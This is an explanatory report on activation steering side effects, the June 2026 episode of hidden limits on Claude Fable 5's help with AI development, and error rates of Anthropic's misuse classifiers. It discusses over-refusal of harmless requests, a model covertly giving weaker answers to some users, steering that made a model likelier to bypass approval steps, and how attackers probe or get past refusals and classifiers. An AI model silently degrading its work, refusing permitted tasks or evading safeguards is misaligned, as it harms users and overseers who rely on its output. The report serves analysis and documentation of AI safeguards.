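Steering degraded social behaviour most, by 76% in the worst case. This category covers flattery, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations. Moral and political judgement also changed a lot. In the most affected areas, average entanglement was above 10% for Llama and around 5% for the other two models. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% throughout. This is worrying because reasoning benchmarks are among the first things a developer would check, and a developer would have seen almost none of these side effects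 there.

Some side effects changed direction between models. Steering to reduce hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. So a developer can't rely on another model's side-effect profile, even for the same method and target. A single entanglement score wouldn't be enough either, because it doesn't show which behaviours moved or in which direction.

Siu and colleagues normally screened out steering directions that changed the model's responses to harmless instructions too much. Without this screen, steering was at least as effective against its target in two of the three areas, but entanglement often more than doubled. The size of the side effects thus depends partly on how strictly the developer screens directions, so that setting should be documented too.

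### Ordinary checks and adversarial prompts

Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering can reduce this over-refusal. Goyal and Daumé studied this use, which many companies would find attractive. The risk is that the model will also start to answer requests it should refuse.

The study tested five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each one, it used the strength that gave the widest gap between compliance with harmless and harmful requests. The results were good by ordinary standards. Most methods made the models more willing to answer harmless requests, while general knowledge, arithmetic and fluency mostly held up. The models also still refused most plainly harmful requests.

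But resistance to adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals, fell by between 5 and 30 percentage points in all 20 combinations of model and method. A plausible reason, according to Goyal and Daumé, is that disguised requests produce activations similar to those of harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests also affects disguised ones. They found the same weakness when they designed the steering to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

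The same thing happened with an unrelated steering target. Steering models to rely more on a document supplied with the question worked, but it also made them easier to distract with irrelevant text. In both cases the chosen strength had passed every test used to choose it. Goyal and Daumé list twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks, none of which had tested whether related safeguards survive adversarial conditions. PRISM's rule doesn't include such a test either. A steering range therefore needs to be reported with the attacks it was tested against, just as a detector's recall does.

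### Fine-tuned models

Almost every model the public uses has been fine-tuned, meaning trained further to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compares the effects of steering against social bias in fine-tuned models and in models with only their initial training. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the models with only initial training, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones.

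Researchers who rely on an overall bias score, which counts only stereotyped answers, can't tell whether steering removed stereotypes or simply disrupted the model's other answers. The paper's proposed explanation, still a hypothesis, is that fine-tuning crowds a model's activations into fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap and a vector can't change one without changing the others. Whether or not this is correct, a developer should measure the usable range on the fine-tuned model that it deploys, because the original model may give much better results.

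### Invented facts before broken text

Multiple-choice tests can't show how steering damages long answers. Braun and colleagues therefore tested steering on summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers, using thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They steered the summaries' topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity at strengths from −5 to 5, usually on 250 documents per setting.

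Quality fell substantially at strengths above 2 in either direction. When steering for toxicity, it fell at strengths above 1 in Llama 8B. The models' safety training worked against toxic output, and strengths high enough to overcome it often produced only loops of toxic words. Larger models tolerated high strengths better than small ones.

As steering strength increased, the models first made up facts that suited the steering. For example, a summary steered towards positive sentiment might include a happy event that wasn't in the article. The text became repetitive only at higher strengths. Many researchers, including Ong and colleagues, set the top of the range where text breaks down. That limit would be too high for summaries, because a model can produce fluent falsehoods below it. A hospital or newspaper would want the range to end where the model starts making up facts.

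Braun's team also compared steering with prompting. On news articles, Llama 1B's average sentiment score was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 when the model was prompted to be optimistic. Adding steering to the neutral prompt gave 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. Steering could raise sentiment much more than prompting did, but only at strengths close to those where quality falls. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective, and prompting did almost no damage to quality.

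Steering and prompting also interact. In Gemma 12B, a steering strength of 0.5 combined with a matching instruction shifted sentiment about as much as a strength of 1.5 alone. A deployer who adds a strongly worded system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, may therefore need only a third of the documented strength. The documented range should specify the system prompt used in testing.

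### Judges that misread steered text

Most of these studies use a "judge", a language model that grades another model's answers, because there are too many answers to grade by hand. Steering can produce text that judges grade incorrectly.

*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for steering reasoning models towards safety. One version, which applied the steering repeatedly over a stretch of text instead of once, could produce degenerate text in a 7-billion-parameter model even when the judge's safety score was good. This result comes from only one model and one setting, but it has a simple explanation, since a judge that checks for harmful content won't find any in gibberish. A developer who chose the strength with the best safety score and checked nothing else could therefore choose one that makes the model's output unusable.

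Steering too strongly sometimes worsens the safety score itself. With Li and colleagues' preferred method, a strength of 2.0 cut the share of unsafe answers from 60% to 15% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 80% to 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Raising the strength to 2.5 reversed part of the gain. Developers can't rely on the safety score to show when steering is too strong, so they need separate checks for coherence and ability, like those in PRISM's rule.

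Judges can also err in the other direction. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered a small Gemma model towards evil, their judge counted answers with words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. The resulting false early peak in the dose–response curve shrank substantially when they gave the judge stricter instructions with examples. An operator who trusted the first curve would have thought a weak dose was already working.

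Judges sometimes disagree about which responses are unsafe. Bonás and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.5 grade all 952 potentially unsafe calls from Llama-3.1-70B, and the two gave different verdicts on 59% of them. Steering cut unsafe responses from 429 to 120 out of 800 by Claude's count, and from 146 to 47 by Grok's. Both counts fell by about 70%, but the drop was 39 percentage points for Claude and 12 for Grok. No humans checked the verdicts, so nobody knows which judge was more accurate. Published results should include the judge's name and the rates with and without steering, since the proportional reduction here was much more stable than the rates.

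### Whether ranges transfer

A sceptic could accept these measurements and still argue that publishing a range is pointless because it won't hold for other prompts or models. The theory does imply that the best strength changes with the context, and the dose needed differed between chat and agent work in Pinto's comparison. PRISM's rule gave a strength of −0.25 for one Ministral model and −1 for a larger one.

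A steering vector's effect also depends on the language of the prompt. Bonás and colleagues built one vector from prompts in each of five languages and tested every vector in all five at a fixed strength. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector reduced unsafe calls by an average of 44 percentage points in its own language, but by only 20 in the others. Hindi was the extreme case. Its own vector cut unsafe calls by 40 points, while vectors from other languages cut them by 5. A range established on English prompts could therefore leave Hindi speakers with almost no protection.

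Steering sometimes transfers to a new model or test. PRISM derived the vectors for its larger models from their smaller siblings, using a mapping fitted on harmless inputs alone. These vectors reduced unsafe calls in both of the larger models for which the rule chose a negative strength, but the researchers still had to choose a new layer and strength for each larger model. With a closely related vector, Llama-3.1-8B's setting also carried over to a separate test in which the tools ran in simulated environments. The share of tasks with an unsafe action fell from 60% to 42%. For Ministral-3-8B, the reduction in that test wasn't statistically significant.

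Another response is to drop the fixed strength and let software calculate one for each piece of text. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, do this with a small classifier at each layer. They train it to tell unwanted text, such as toxic comments, from neutral text that steering should leave alone. For each token, the classifier gives a number g between 0 and 1, and the software blends the original activation with the steered one:

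new activation = (1 − g) × original + g × steered

A token that scores 0 stays unchanged, one that scores 1 gets the full shift, and one that scores 0.3 gets 30% of it. The calculation adds very little to the computation needed to run the model. It also directly addresses the example of the furniture and joy prompts, because it leaves text that needs no shift unchanged.

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use a limit instead of a classifier. They record the activations of prompts that naturally produce the desired behaviour and measure each one's distance from the centre of the group. They set the boundary at the distance that includes 95% of them. For each new token, the software applies the largest strength that keeps the activation inside the boundary, or, if none does, the strength that brings it closest. On all six models tested, the adaptive method had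 a higher average steering performance across seven datasets than either of two fixed strengths, although a fixed strength scored higher on some individual datasets.

Adaptive steering reduces side effects but has drawbacks. Braun and colleagues tried a simple version that skips any token already closer to the target behaviour than the average positive example. It reduced the damage to summaries but also weakened the control. Siu and colleagues found that conditional steering, which acts only on prompts that meet a condition, generally gave a better balance than steering every prompt. In one experiment on hallucination, though, it made Llama more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests. It also worked badly when bias was the target, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the condition, so the steering switched on too often.

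That last failure is essentially a false alarm. An adaptive method contains a detector that decides when and how much to steer, so a developer would have to document it as both a detector and an intervention:

| Field | Fixed strength | Adaptive strength |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Lowest and highest strengths that passed the tests | The rule that sets the strength, any upper limit, and the strengths it produces on ordinary traffic |
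| Reference data | Prompts used to build the vector | Also the examples of text to steer and text to leave alone |
| Errors | Share of answers with too little effect or too much damage | Also how often it steers harmless text and how often it misses its target |
| Side effects | Changes in other behaviour with steering on and off | The same, reported separately for text it steers and text it should leave alone |
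| Conditions | Model version, languages, tasks and system prompt | Also kinds of text that the reference examples don't cover |

The strengths produced on ordinary traffic are especially important because a deployer can't predict them from the rule alone. Even a boundary at 95% could allow large shifts in a model whose activations vary widely. A developer could run a week of harmless traffic through the system and publish how many tokens it steered, along with the typical and highest strengths.

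Adaptive methods answer only part of the objection, because they handle differences between prompts but, like a fixed strength, need new tests for each new version of the model. The rule for choosing a strength transfers between models much better than the strengths themselves. Bonás and colleagues applied the same limits on damage to six models and got very different strengths, but a reader who knows those limits can interpret each one. A developer could keep its rule across versions and publish the new strengths each time, though outsiders would still need a way to check and reproduce them.

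## Claude Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development requests

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with runtime controls that made it less helpful to people building frontier AI models, meaning models about as capable as the best available. Users couldn't see when the controls had acted. The controls could include steering vectors, and Anthropic published almost nothing about their settings. Within days, it replaced them with a visible control. The episode is a good test of the common objection that publishing operating ranges helps people evade the controls.

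### From launch to reversal

Fable 5 went on general release on 9 June. It has the same parameters as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but more safeguards. In the launch post, Anthropic promised to discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn". It then described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When a classifier fires, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The post didn't mention any limits on AI development requests.

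Those limits appeared only in a paragraph of the 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes that paragraph at length. Anthropic wrote that it would use "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" to limit Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at frontier model development. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on and leaves most of the model's parameters unchanged. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, and the user would see no notice. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

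The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert reproduced Anthropic's reasons for the limits in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted a technical barrier against the companies most willing to ignore the ban.

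Researchers and developers began objecting within hours. On 10 June, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic would make the limits visible. An Anthropic spokesperson apologised and called the original design "the wrong tradeoff". Willison reproduced a statement from Anthropic's developer account promising that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week. The company published a revised system card on 11 June.

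### The original card as a label

Anthropic's changelog for the revised card lists changes to its account of these limits in three places: the paragraph on new safeguards, the section on alignment risk and the section on model welfare. Together they filled in a drug-style label like this:

| Field | Disclosed in the original card | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Limiting help with frontier model development, such as pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and chip design | Where this ends and ordinary machine learning begins |
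| Range | Three examples of methods | Which methods were running, and at what strength |
| Failure threshold | Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures | The settings at which this happened, and any attacks tested |
| Side effects | No increase in the model's apparent distress, and a footnote on alignment that Anthropic later removed | Wrongly flagged requests, and worse answers to legitimate ones |
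| Affected groups | About 0.03% of traffic, in under 0.1% of organisations | The kinds of organisation and work affected |

The sixth field, revision history, was naturally empty at launch.

The card didn't make clear how much worse the answers would be. "Less effective" could mean that Fable 5 left out its best ideas or that it gave users faulty code. Willison assumed something close to the second and wrote that the model "silently corrupts its replies". Anthropic may have meant something milder, but it had published no figures to show this.

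The reach estimate is the only number in the paragraph that resembles a side-effect rate, but it doesn't distinguish rival labs from other users. In a million requests, 0.03% is 300. All 300 could come from rival labs, or 200 could come from students and startups. The rate among machine-learning requests must also have been higher than 0.03%, because the estimate is a share of all traffic, most of which presumably has nothing to do with machine learning.

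The share of requests affected could be much higher at some organisations than across all traffic. If 0.1% of organisations accounted for nearly all the affected requests and each sent an average number of requests, the limits would have weakened about 30% of their requests. If they each sent ten times the average, the share would be about 3%. A company deciding whether to use Fable 5 for its machine-learning work would need to know which estimate was closer to the truth.

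### Anthropic's case for hiding the limits

Anthropic argued that people can probe a visible control. If a notice appears whenever a request triggers the classifier, a rival lab can keep rewording the request until no notice appears. To withstand this, the classifier has to cover many wordings and neighbouring topics, so it also catches more legitimate work. A hidden control gives much less feedback, so it can be narrower and cause fewer false positives.

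Hiding the limits makes it harder for a lab to find wordings that avoid them. Suppose the limits cut Fable 5's success rate on some training task from 80% to 60% (figures chosen only for the arithmetic). A single failure could be bad luck, so the lab would have to estimate the success rate for each wording. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, it would need about 80 attempts with the wording being tested and another 80 with a wording known not to trigger the limits. Testing 50 wordings would take about 4,000 attempts, all of which someone would have to grade. With a visible notice, the lab would need only one attempt per wording, or 50 in total.

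Anthropic apologized but didn't withdraw its argument. It still seems to have believed that making the limits visible would have some downside for legitimate users, but had decided that the downside was worth accepting. The spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. In its revised *System Card* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and would improve precision later.

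### The critics' case

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), which a software developer published on launch day, explains that a user who gets bad advice on an AI component can't tell whether the model was confused, the problem has no solution, or a hidden restriction is active. Ready runs a small travel app and trained its reranker, a model that puts search results in a better order, without outside help. Startups now routinely train models like this with techniques that only AI labs used a few years ago, and they couldn't tell from Anthropic's examples of frontier work whether the restriction covered them.

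The number of attempts needed to probe the limits strengthens this complaint. A well-funded lab can pay for 4,000 attempts, but a startup can't learn anything from one disappointing answer. Hiding the limits therefore slowed down the labs Anthropic was worried about, but it left small companies with almost no way to detect a mistake.

Lambert argued that a model that gets less intelligent without notifying the user is "categorically misaligned AI". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it supported the claim that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. The criticism was significant because, as Goldman noted, some of the critics were AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

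Other critics objected to restricting AI research at all. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while limiting everyone else's. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect telling reporters that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research. A visible notice doesn't address this objection, and Willison, who welcomed the notice, still wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

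The critics were probably right on the narrower question of hiding the limits. Fewer false positives help only if each one does about the same amount of harm, and a hidden one can do far more than a visible one. Suppose a legitimate user loses five minutes to a visible fallback but a working day of debugging, or 480 minutes, to a hidden one. The visible control could then make 96 times as many mistakes before it took more of users' time in total. This comparison also leaves out the people whose requests Anthropic never touched but who now had a reason to distrust every odd answer about machine learning.

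### Which disclosures help evasion

A developer can disclose that a control exists, that it has just fired, how often it makes mistakes, or exactly how it is set. These disclosures differ a lot in how much they help an attacker, and the argument that disclosure helps evasion doesn't account for that difference.

Anthropic itself disclosed that the control exists, so it evidently thought the risk of disclosure was acceptable. Any lab breaking the terms of service already had reason to expect some enforcement. The public benefit was large, because critics learned enough from one paragraph to get the policy changed in about a day.

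The disclosure also put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because a developer that used the same controls and kept quiet would have avoided the backlash, at least until someone found out. Willison believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. If disclosure is voluntary, other companies could conclude from this episode that they should keep their hidden controls secret, which is a good reason to require developers to disclose that such controls exist.

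**Disclosing that the control has fired** helps attackers most, for the reason Anthropic gave, but it is also the disclosure users most need, because it resolves Ready's uncertainty about the answer in front of them. A developer can reduce the risk by looking for accounts that repeatedly trigger the control. Anthropic could already do this, because it had announced at launch that it would keep all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. However, The Decoder reported that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the model because of the retention policy.

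Attackers can find a control hard to beat even when they know it has fired, as Fable 5's visible cybersecurity classifiers show. In an internal test, Anthropic let an automated attacker rewind the conversation whenever a classifier blocked it. The attacker completed 5% of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute did better. It needed only a few hours to get answers to single harmful questions, but by launch it hadn't reliably gotten Fable 5 to complete long tasks.

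These results make it difficult to argue that controls must be hidden to work, though they don't show that a visible control on AI development would be equally hard to beat. Lambert reasonably asked why AI development couldn't have had a visible classifier from the start. The likely reason, which Anthropic gave, is that the classifier would have been too broad. Anthropic's biology classifier caught most requests in the field, and a similarly broad one for machine learning would have caught requests from a great many ordinary software companies.

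Publishing a control's overall false-positive rate would barely help an attacker. Even a detailed breakdown would be fairly safe if it covered only harmless work, such as the share of reranker or image-model projects wrongly flagged. Recall is more sensitive when broken down by wording or request length, so a developer could publish detailed false-positive rates but only an overall recall figure. Neither the original nor the revised version of Anthropic's paragraph on the AI development limits includes either measure, although the company has published some error rates for its misuse classifiers.

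The danger of disclosing exactly how a limit is set depends on the method. A rival lab using Fable 5 through Anthropic's servers can't see or change the activations, so it would gain very little from learning a steering strength. It would gain more from the wording of a prompt modification, because it could write requests that contradict the added instructions. A detector's training examples would be even more useful, because they indicate which kinds of request the detector has never seen.

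The objection is therefore strong against disclosing when a control has fired, the prompts it adds or its training examples, but weak against disclosing that a control exists, its false-positive rates or its steering strength. Oddly, Anthropic now tells users when the control fires, which is generally the riskiest of the four to disclose, but hasn't published a false-positive rate, which would help users at very little risk.

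### What the revised card kept and removed

The revised card clearly explains how the new control works. In Claude's apps, users see which model answered. Through the API, the request fails and returns a refusal category, unless the developer has opted in to an automatic fallback. Anthropic also kept its three examples of frontier work and wrote that the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research".

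Its changelog is better than the lithium label's revision history because Anthropic described the changes as well as dating them. It even lists the removal of the word "further", which Anthropic cut because the AI development limits were now the same kind of safeguard as the others.

But the changelog describes the old text without preserving it. The revised paragraph omits the three methods, the 0.03% estimate and the statement that users wouldn't see the limits. The changelog leaves out that statement too, and mentions only that a fallback replaced "the initial version" of the safeguards. Someone who starts with the current card could easily miss that the first version was hidden, which was the reason for the change. Posts by Ready, Willison and Lambert still contain the original wording, but the history of a safety control shouldn't depend on its critics having quoted it.

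The removed footnote is a more serious loss. According to the changelog, which doesn't reproduce it, the footnote concerned the alignment properties of models running with the first version of the safeguards, and Anthropic removed it as "no longer relevant". It belonged to a section on the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. Those developers could have trouble telling a model that Anthropic had deliberately weakened from one that was sabotaging their work for reasons of its own. Anyone who used Fable 5 for machine learning during its first days could still want to know what Anthropic had found about this.

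Section 7.6, on model welfare, now has the fullest account of the first version. Anthropic studies whether its models show signs of distress, in case they have welfare that matters. Early prototypes of the hidden limits caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in running copies of the model. Anthropic then tracked distress during development using outward signs and probes on the model's activations. It found that the launched version caused no more apparent distress than the model showed without the safeguards.

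At least one prototype of the control failed badly before launch. Anthropic could have compared answers to legitimate machine-learning questions with the control on and off, and may have done so, but Section 7.6 includes no such result. The reasoning failures are also hard to interpret, because they could have come from too much steering or from one of the other methods.

It is unclear whether Anthropic kept the classifier in Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 1 September, introduces its extra safeguards with biology and cybersecurity as examples. The introduction doesn't mention AI development, but this doesn't show that Anthropic dropped the classifier. A revision history that tracked each control from one model to the next would show whether it did.

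### How Anthropic documents steering in its own research

The same system card shows that Anthropic can document steering well. Section 6.5.1.2 describes an experiment on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Safety results would be misleading if a model behaved well only because it recognised a test, so Anthropic steered Mythos 5 away from its internal representations of being tested and then checked whether it behaved worse.

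Here is that experiment beside what the card disclosed about the hidden limits:

| Detail | Evaluation-awareness experiment | Hidden limits on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | Three, with one pair of source prompts quoted in full and the others described | Not described |
| Strength | 0.01, with the scaling rule | Not given |
| Comparison | The unsteered model and five control vectors | The model without safeguards, for apparent distress |
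| Test set | 200 scenarios, chosen to include more cases where the model mentions being tested | Not described |
| Effects measured | Six kinds of misaligned behaviour, with error bars | Apparent distress, and whatever the removed footnote covered |
| Known weaknesses | One vector may also make the model friendlier and more conversational | Not described |

A steering strength of 1 equals the average size of an activation in the model's middle layer, so a strength of 0.01 pushes activations by about 1% of that size. Anthropic applied the push at every layer, so the combined effect is larger than a single 1% push would produce. The control vectors came from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving. They show how much behaviour changes when researchers steer a model in an arbitrary direction.

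Anthropic reports a similar experiment in Section 6.4.2.2, on whether the model recognises that its work will be graded. It quotes the prompts behind all three vectors and again includes a control. Steering against this awareness made the model less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or announce that it was following instructions. Side effects are less well documented, because Anthropic quantified only these habits and the model's training reward. The experiment also used a somewhat different version of Mythos 5.

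The risk of evasion justifies some of this difference. Anthropic could freely publish the prompts and vectors from a research experiment because nobody can evade an experiment, while the same details about a live control might help a rival lab. But this risk doesn't explain the missing data on side effects. A table of how the hidden limits changed Fable 5's answers on harmless machine-learning tasks would have helped evaders very little.

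The evaluation-awareness results also suggest such a table was needed. At a strength of 0.01, the loss of output quality was negligible, but steering against one of the three vectors made the model clearly more willing to bypass approval steps and accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. Some of the control vectors changed the overall misalignment score by a comparable amount, so part of the effect may come from steering in general. If Anthropic used steering vectors in the hidden limits, the vectors could have changed much more than Fable 5's skill at building AI models, and users would have seen no sign of it in the model's fluent answers.

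## Error rates Anthropic publishes for its misuse classifiers

Anthropic has published far more numbers about the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 against cyber, biological and chemical misuse than about the hidden limits on AI development. The numbers cover how many sessions the classifiers interrupt and how long testers attacked them. For a newer monitoring method, Anthropic also gives a detection rate and a false-positive rate. These figures are useful but easy to misread, because none of them is the probability that a flagged request was harmful.

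### What triggers the classifiers and what users see

Fable 5's classifiers are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and dangerous material in the model's answers. When one fires, the user gets a notice and an answer from a weaker model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and, for biology, Claude Opus 5 by August 2026.

Anthropic trains these classifiers from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) introduced the method, in which a language model uses the rules to generate many training examples. To change what a classifier blocks, Anthropic can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain it.

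Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
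| Benign | Debugging, patching, analysing logs | Allow |

The biology classifier was much blunter. At launch, it blocked almost every biology question, including harmless ones.

On Claude Opus 5, a later model, the checks cover everything the model reads, not just the user's question. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists files, memory and search results among the things that can trigger a fallback, so a user could ask a harmless question and get the weaker model because of an attached file.

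### How many blocks are mistakes

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. This figure averages very different users. A novelist might never have seen a fallback, while someone asking about blood test results would have seen one almost every time.

Anthropic also blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin catches more dangerous requests, and it means that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary usually reaches only low-risk material. It also makes mistakes hard to count, because some blocks of harmless work are intentional.

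KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) describes one such case. A software engineer asked Claude to look for simple vulnerabilities in the engineer's own project. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, and then the cyber safeguards stopped the work. The engineer didn't say which Claude model this was. Anthropic's usage policy allows security research on systems the user owns, but a classifier can't determine who owns a project. Under Anthropic's categories for Fable 5, this might not be a false positive, although most people would call it one, because finding simple flaws is low-risk dual use, which the classifier partly blocks on purpose.

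How a developer defines a correct block can greatly change the error rate. Suppose a classifier triggers 50,000 fallbacks, of which 500 involve people planning harm, 20,000 involve professionals doing high-risk work such as penetration testing, and 29,500 involve everyone else. Precision is 41% if a correct block is one in a category that the classifier should always block, but 1% if it is one that stops someone planning harm. These figures are invented, but a developer publishing real ones should state which definition it used.

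Fallbacks also affect people testing the model. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

### Two changes after launch

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its cyber safeguards, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic announced a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but Anthropic didn't say by how much.

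On 7 August, Anthropic loosened its biology classifier, which sends flagged requests to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer of these fallbacks in Anthropic's own testing. Users should see far fewer fallbacks on everyday health questions, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but did not give a rate.

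Both times, Anthropic quantified what had improved but only described what might have got worse. This makes the 85% hard to interpret. Suppose the old classifier produced 1,000 biology fallbacks, 100 of them for dangerous requests. An 85% cut removes 850 fallbacks. Those 850 could all be for harmless requests, or they could include all 100 dangerous ones. Recall figures from before and after the change would show whether the new classifier misses more dangerous requests.

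These figures are for Fable 5 between June and August. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and a company using either would need figures for that version.

### Tests by attackers

Section 3.3 of the Fable 5 system card covers attacks on the cyber safeguards by Anthropic staff, the UK's AI Security Institute, bug bounty hunters and other outside testers. Anthropic concludes in the card's summary that breaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

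The bug bounty ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short testing period. Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests that another outside tester sent, whether plain or combined with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. In Anthropic's internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short, usually simple hacking task, and Fable 5 resisted better than the company's earlier public models. By launch, Anthropic had seen no successful attacks on more realistic tasks.

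More than 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak is a good result, but it does not rule out a fairly high rate of discovery. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about three per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. Ten people working full time would reach 333 hours within a week. This assumes that they are as skilled as the bounty hunters and that discoveries come at a steady rate, neither of which is certain. Hours of effort are a sensible measure to report because Anthropic's stated goal is to make attacks slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

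### From the 2025 classifiers to their successor

Anthropic has a longer record of publishing figures for its classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe its successor, the two-stage system of probe and classifier that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 2025 figures are now mainly of historical interest:

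| Measure | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real traffic refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Computing cost | 23% on top of the model's own | 3.5% of the previous generation's |
| Red-teaming (attacks by testers) | Thousands of hours | About 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts |

The two computing costs have different baselines. If the previous generation added 23%, the new system would add about 0.8%.

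Cunningham's team built its own version of the previous generation, and that version refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The new system refuses about 87% less than the 0.38% rate but only about a third less than the 0.073% rate, so the first comparison alone overstates how much the new design reduces refusals.

The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged, including any it flagged correctly. It came from a month-long shadow deployment, in which classifiers score real traffic without acting on it. The paper also reports that the first-stage probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a step users can't observe. At these rates, a million queries would produce about 55,000 first-stage alarms but only 500 refusals.

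The classifiers' refusal rates varied with the traffic, even at the same thresholds. The researchers set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, two of them refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, although it had the same refusal rate on WildChat. A biologist would therefore learn little from the WildChat figure about how often their own requests would be refused.

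Cunningham and colleagues reported how many serious vulnerabilities testers found per attempt, which is more informative than a count of hours alone. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation and one in 198,000 on the new system. These results favour the new system and suggest a large improvement, but they are not conclusive because the new rate rests on a single vulnerability. At the old rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

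Bounty results can also understate what experts can do. For an intermediate version of the system, bounty participants found no technique that worked on all the target questions, but expert testers outside the programme later found one after substantial effort.

### How Claude assesses its own conversations

In October 2026, Anthropic published both a recall figure and a false-positive rate for a different kind of control. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude judges each conversation straight after responding. The software adds a short instruction that the user doesn't see, and Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a human should review it and whether Claude refused. Claude also gives a one-sentence reason.

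The method needs little extra computing because the calculations Claude made while reading the conversation are still in memory. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), it adds less than 2% to the computing needed to run the model.

Zhang and colleagues found that, at a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Fable 5 catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marks as potentially harmful and 94% of conversations that need urgent review. 凤凰网 reported that, in a test of four model sizes, recall at the same false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. The 96% presumably comes from a different test set than Fable 5's 78%, so anyone quoting either number should name the model and the test.

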